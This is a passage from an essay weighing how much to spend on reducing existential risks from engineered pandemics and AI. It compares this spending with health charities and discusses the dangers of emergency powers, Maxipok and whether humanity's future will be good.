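
People can also make themselves safer by giving up something valuable, such as faster scientific progress. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers the danger that advances in biology will let terrorists engineer deadly viruses. In his model, a one-year pause in science would delay this danger by a year, but people would later be slightly poorer and less healthy than they would otherwise be.

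Clancy compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his more realistic model, science does 69 times as much good if new viruses pose no danger. He then adds the danger, using estimates derived from the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply that engineered pandemics will raise each person's yearly risk of death by 0.0021 percentage points, which lowers the multiple only to 68. The experts' answers imply an increase of 0.0385 points, which lowers it to 48. The harm would cancel out the benefits at an increase of about 0.13 points, more than three times the experts' figure.

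Those calculations leave out extinction. The experts' answers imply a 0.0228 percent yearly chance that an engineered virus kills everyone, and the superforecasters' imply about 0.0002 percent. In one version of the model, not accelerating science is better if the future is worth more than about 100 years of current welfare on the experts' estimate, or more than 10,000 years on the superforecasters'. Someone who thinks humanity has a long future therefore has to decide which group to trust, and Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

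The starting date matters much less. Clancy assumes that the danger begins in about 2038, and he discounts by 2 percent a year because the world may change so much that past trends no longer apply. A danger that starts in 15 years then counts about 74 percent as much as one that starts now, so moving the start to today would raise the harm from bringing it forward by about a third at most. If the danger has already begun, faster science can't bring it forward and does no harm of this kind.

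### A budget in computing power

One can also fix a budget and estimate how much risk it would remove, instead of looking for the best budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does this for an AI company's computing power. It assumes that the company initially uses 50 percent to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research, and 45 percent to serve customers. At this rate, the company would take 18 months to get from an AI system that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human experts.

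A regulator then moves computing power into safety research, on the condition that customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months of service. If the original chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent, taking the computing power from customers and using more of it early lowers the chance to 51 percent. An original chance of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Letting the regulator also slow capability research would lower the risk by less than another percentage point at this budget.

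In both cases, the plan roughly halves the total hazard over the period. If it also halved a 1 percent risk, customers would give up the same two months of service to cut the risk by only half a percentage point. That would probably still be well worth it if losing control meant that everyone died, since half a point is worth $50,000 per American at $10 million per life. But Gan's results depend on the assumption that safety research reliably produces knowledge that lowers the hazard. He describes the percentages as results for a hypothetical scenario, not estimates of the real risk.

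Gan also asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. Customers alone should give it up if they would get more than 63.5 percent of it once the research is finished, because delaying the research would then harm them a lot. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. With a larger budget, a larger share should come from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

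### Actual spending and low estimates of the risk

Published figures for spending on AI safety are old. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. Both numbers have surely risen, but spending is still far below the proposed budgets. One percent of American output is about $280 billion a year. If spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, it would still be less than 2 percent of that amount. By comparison, the Biden administration's biodefence request came to almost $18 billion a year.

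Companies' plans for computing power are a poor guide to what they spend. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. OpenAI has since disbanded the team that led this work. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

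How much more people should spend depends on the size of the risk and how much the spending would reduce it. The table shows the most the United States should pay over a decade for a programme that removes a given fraction of an extinction risk. It counts only American lives, valued at $10 million each, and ignores discounting.

| Risk over the decade | Removes 0.1% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 10% |
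|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $165 billion | $1.65 trillion | $16.5 trillion |
| 1% | $33 billion | $330 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| 0.1% | $3.3 billion | $33 billion | $330 billion |
| 0.01% | $330 million | $3.3 billion | $33 billion |

The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, or about 0.05 percent per decade if spread evenly. Eliminating one decade's risk would be worth $1.65 trillion to the United States, while spending 1 percent of output for ten years would cost $2.8 trillion. On this estimate, saving American lives alone can't justify spending that much on AI risk, even if it eliminated the decade's risk entirely. Justifying it would require a higher estimate of the risk, or giving some weight to other countries and future generations.

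A smaller increase is much easier to defend. At the same low estimate of the risk, a programme that removed 1 percent of it would be worth about $1.65 billion a year, more than 30 times what the world spent in 2020. If it removed only 0.1 percent, it would still be worth $165 million a year. So even on pessimistic assumptions about both the risk and the remedies, spending in 2020 was too low, as long as there were programmes at those prices that worked at all. Whether spending is still too low depends on how much it has grown and on whether the best remaining projects are nearly as good as those already funded.

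## Competing uses of the money and limits on what may be done

Spending on existential risk has to compete with other good causes, and some ways of reducing the risk may be wrong even if they work.

### Comparison with the best health charities

Suppose that spending $1 billion would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would prevent 80,000 deaths in expectation, at $12,500 each. The US government should consider this an excellent purchase even if it counts only American lives. About 3,300 of the 80,000 would be Americans, so saving each American life would cost about $300,000, far less than the roughly $10 million at which the government values one.

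A donor who cares equally about people everywhere has better options. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives the average cost per life saved for its four recommended programmes, based on money it directed to them in 2022–2024. The averages are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their infants, and $5,500 for bed nets. At $4,500 per life, $1 billion would save about 220,000 people, nearly three times as many as in the illustration.

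The table adds Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package of measures, on the assumption that people everywhere benefit from it as much as Americans do.

| Use of the money | Cost per expected death prevented, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommended programmes | $3,500 to $5,500 |
| $1 billion that cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 |
| The $400 billion package, if it cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.5 points | $18,000 |
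| The same package, if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $90,000 |

So if we set aside the far future, other good causes can be a better use of money than reducing existential risk, even though spending on existential risk easily passes a government's test. The evidence for the charities is also much better. GiveWell relies on many high-quality studies, whereas the 1 in 100,000 figure is invented and Shulman and Thornley's figures are educated guesses. However, the table doesn't count the smaller pandemics that the package would prevent.

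The gap may be smaller than it appears from GiveWell's averages. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. According to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), this money has saved over 100,000 lives. That is roughly $10,000 per life, though both numbers are minimums and some of the money may have improved lives without saving them.

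The charities' advantage would also shrink at a larger scale. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Even if donors could prevent all of those deaths at $4,500 each, they would spend $2.7 billion a year, while the package costs $40 billion a year. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice what it committed in 2025. It could probably use another billion well, but someone trying to spend $40 billion a year would soon have to pay far more for each life saved. The comparison is therefore a strong objection to giving the next $1 million to existential risk, but a weaker one to a large government programme.

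Giving some weight to later generations can reverse the ranking. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, the $1 billion in the illustration saves a year of life for about $310. A charity that saves a small child for $4,500 and gives her 60 more years spends $75 per year of life. But suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every later century, so that humanity would last another five centuries on average if it survived this one. Counting the people of those centuries lowers the cost of reducing extinction risk to about $25 per year of life. This leaves out the descendants of the children the charity saves, but it shows that a donor doesn't need to accept the hinge claim, or expect a future of trillions of people, to prefer reducing existential risk.

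Setting the far future aside also changes which dangers deserve money. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), by the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, opens with a remark by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". For someone who counts only living people, whether a danger is existential hardly matters, because a disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity and is ten times as likely as extinction causes just as many expected deaths.

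In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp doubt that anyone can neatly separate existential disasters from ordinary ones. They point out that hazards interact with one another and with weaknesses in society, so a catastrophe that could not kill everyone by itself might still make extinction more likely. If they are right, spending on ordinary disasters competes less with spending on existential risk than it seems to.

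### Singer's proposal

In an essay republished by Common Dreams (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people should reduce the risk of extinction by means that also help those alive now and in the near future. This would avoid choosing between present and future people. He grants that we could be living at the start of the brief period in which life spreads through the galaxy, as Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, had suggested.

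He gives the examples of helping people escape poverty and get an education. He thinks that if we are at the hinge of history, these are about as likely as almost anything else to move things in the right direction. If we aren't, they will still have been good things to do.

This would make the hinge claim irrelevant to what people should do, but only if the first half of the reasoning is correct. Work aimed directly at a danger might reduce it far more than spending on schools and poverty would. Bostrom made a similar complaint about "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", a phrase that Cremer and Kemp quote critically. Suppose $1 billion spent on schools and poverty does as much immediate good as saving 220,000 lives and cuts extinction risk by 1 in 10 million, while the same amount spent on research into dangerous pathogens cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. Schools and poverty are the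 better choice if only people alive today count, but pathogen research is better if future people count too and survival would give humanity another five centuries.

Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured how education affects extinction risk. Educated voters might choose more careful governments, but richer and better educated countries might also develop dangerous technologies sooner. Singer gives no evidence that general progress reduces the risk as much as targeted work does, and it would be surprising if the best way to improve education were also the best way to prevent an engineered pandemic.

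Singer's rule is more defensible than his examples. Anything that lowers the risk over the next few decades also helps people alive now, so the rule allows vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety. It mainly excludes measures such as refuges. If two measures reduce existential risk equally, under the rule we would prefer the one with other benefits, such as a wastewater network that also detects ordinary outbreaks.

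### Emergency powers

Singer also worries about what people might do in humanity's name. He cites Torres's argument that seeing the world in terms of existential risk can make every other problem seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves our chances of survival. Torres told the magazine Farsight that "true believers" in longtermism could use it to justify extreme measures, including violence. Singer doesn't accuse today's longtermists of wanting atrocities, but he notes that Marx did not foresee what governments would do in his name.

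Cremer and Kemp support the point with examples of governments that used a crisis to gain power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it became a basis for mass surveillance. The danger of nuclear war led to greater secrecy and gave the president sole power to launch an attack. Kemp calls this general tendency the "Stomp Reflex". CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) records that he had already warned about it in a BBC article during the COVID-19 pandemic.

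Some statistical evidence suggests that emergency powers don't make people safer. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared how countries with different constitutional emergency provisions coped with natural disasters. More people died where the provisions gave the executive greater advantages, and basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for taking more power. But this is a correlation, and findings about natural disasters may not apply to a threat like a pathogen that someone is still designing.

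Bostrom made the most extreme proposal in a 2019 paper on what would happen if a new technology let small groups destroy civilisation. He suggested that stable protection might require a powerful form of global governance and constant surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing cameras and microphones. In some scenarios, the system would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. Cremer and Kemp object that aspiring autocrats could exploit such recommendations, and that the states and companies that would run the system are among the main creators of the dangers.

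They think people too rarely consider stopping dangerous technologies. They cite a 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification, which they say seems to have curtailed research on it. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a forum post, defends the alternative of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It assumes that technological development as a whole is very hard to stop, but concedes that one may reasonably question this. Where a ban would work, it might be much cheaper than a research programme, so a severe risk would justify prompt action without much spending.

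The version of the argument from risk that appeals to present people's interests has an important safeguard, because it limits what a government should pay. Suppose a surveillance system would cost $1,000 per American and cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth $10,000 to each of them. The government still shouldn't fund it if people would need more than $9,000 on average to accept being watched. The version that appeals to the long-run future sets no such limit, which is why Shulman and Thornley think it "overshoots".

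A cost-benefit test can approve a measure that violates people's rights. If the average American would accept $2,000 to live under a surveillance system, the system could pass the test even though some citizens would refuse at any price and the government might use it to imprison its opponents. Ordinary standards protect people only if they include constitutional limits, courts and elections as well as a comparison of costs and benefits.

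Governments can also declare an emergency without relying on the claim that ours is the most important time in history. American presidents gained control of nuclear weapons because people feared a nuclear war, whatever they thought about the importance of the 20th century. Bostrom's surveillance proposal doesn't depend on the claim either.

Talking about risk might even make matters worse. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) distinguishes a threat, a direct and looming cause of harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. An army can stand down after defeating an invasion, but a government that tries to remove every condition for a possible catastrophe may find reasons to supervise laboratories, software and private conversations, and may never be able to say it has finished. Someone who believes in a brief time of perils can at least expect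 the emergency to end, but ordinary politics could still be suspended for "the next few centuries".

The best protection is probably to set limits on what may be done separately from the argument for spending. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider proposed policies, partly because people who would bear a risk are unlikely to approve of sacrificing a billion lives for a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley also give the public a role, by limiting spending to what people are willing to pay, but in their method experts estimate the risks. Cremer and Kemp distrust such estimates because a precise number can hide a personal judgement. Citizens need some estimates to choose between programmes, but they can ask several groups with different views to make them.

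Most of the measures Shulman and Thornley propose need no emergency powers. A legislature can pay for vaccines and protective equipment through an ordinary budget, so the danger that emergency powers will be abused is a poor reason not to fund them.

### Improving the future as well as prolonging it

People who care mainly about the long-run future could also spend the money on other ways of shaping it. Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule can lead people to choose the worse of two options.

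In its main example, terrorists will be able to kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. Forming a strong world government would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from this cause during the century. But the government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase control over citizens, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. Maxipok implies that the government should be formed despite these losses.

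MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an act into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, an act changes the expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

where 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for the act. The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The government does more harm than good unless it removes a risk of more than 5 percent.

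The example counts against the world government only if the danger is temporary or the government would not protect people for long. If biological weapons also posed a 1 percent risk in every later century, then without the government humanity could expect to survive about 99 more centuries. A government that kept humanity safe for 1,000 centuries would be worth far more than that, even if each century under it were worth 5 percent less.

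Maxipok would be a good rule if the future were almost certain to be either extremely good or nearly worthless, since avoiding the worthless outcomes would then be all that mattered. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect this:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually learn what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care.
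- There might be a limit to how good things can get, so that most civilisations that survive would come close to it. They reply that groups could still produce terrible things alongside good ones, and that there is no similar limit on badness.
- The best use of resources might be a thousand times better than almost any other, so that only nearly perfect futures would count. They are agnostic about this, but note that people might divide space between them. If one group used a third of it in the best way, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

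They argue convincingly that the future could have many different values between the two extremes, but it's harder to know whether anyone today can choose among them. They argue that AI could make some institutions permanent this century, and that settling space could do the same, because whoever first settles a star system could defend it against any attacker. They think such a development is at least as likely as extinction this century. Their suggestions include international treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and preventing any one country or company from controlling advanced AI.

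Making the whole future 0.1 percent better is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, so even a small improvement could compete with preventing extinction. But people usually find it easier to agree that extinction would be bad than to agree on which institutions should last forever, and donors who support opposing constitutions may cancel out each other's efforts. Measures that keep decisions open avoid some of this disagreement.

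This objection applies mainly to the long-run case. People who care only about those now alive have no direct interest in who owns a distant star system, but they do have an interest in avoiding tyranny and might also reject the world government. If it made their lives 5 percent worse for 40 years, they would each lose the equivalent of two good years, while removing a 1 percent risk of death would gain them less than five months.

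The alternative also depends more on the present being special than the argument from risk alone does, because a permanent settlement can happen only once, while a severe danger might recur every century. Donors who fund efforts to influence the settlement now are betting that it will come soon, or that today's decisions will shape it when it does.

### Whether the future will be good

The long-run case for preventing extinction assumes that it would be good for humanity to survive. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the future will be worth 100 and a 10 percent chance that it will be worth −100. Its expected value is 80, so the case is a fifth weaker than if a value of 100 were certain. If the bad future would be worth −900 instead, the expected value is zero and the long-run case disappears.

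MacAskill and Assadi show that one view about value could make promoting extinction look like one of the best things to do. On this view, a happy society of 100 billion people is already close to the best possible outcome, but suffering gets worse without limit as more beings suffer. Humanity's descendants could reach about 10^22 star systems, and filling them all with misery would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the happy society is good. Even a 1 in 10^22 chance of that would then make survival bad on balance.

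They present this as a difficulty for the view, and it gives little reason to stop preventing extinction. The conclusion requires that goodness has a limit and badness does not, and it depends on a probability too small for anyone to estimate. People who distrust longtermist arguments from tiny chances of vast value should distrust this one too.

Moderate doubts are more reasonable. Ord answers that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to consider what kind of future it wants, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't wait until then to decide what is valuable, because they need some idea of which futures are terrible to know what to avoid. That is true, but nearly everyone agrees that permanent tyranny would be terrible, and survivors who remain free can correct other mistakes later. So these doubts support spending some of the money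 on preventing lasting tyranny.

None of this affects the case based on present people's interests. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from existing. On her view, preventing a catastrophe in 2040 would spare the people alive then from those harms, however good or bad life would be in the year 10,000.
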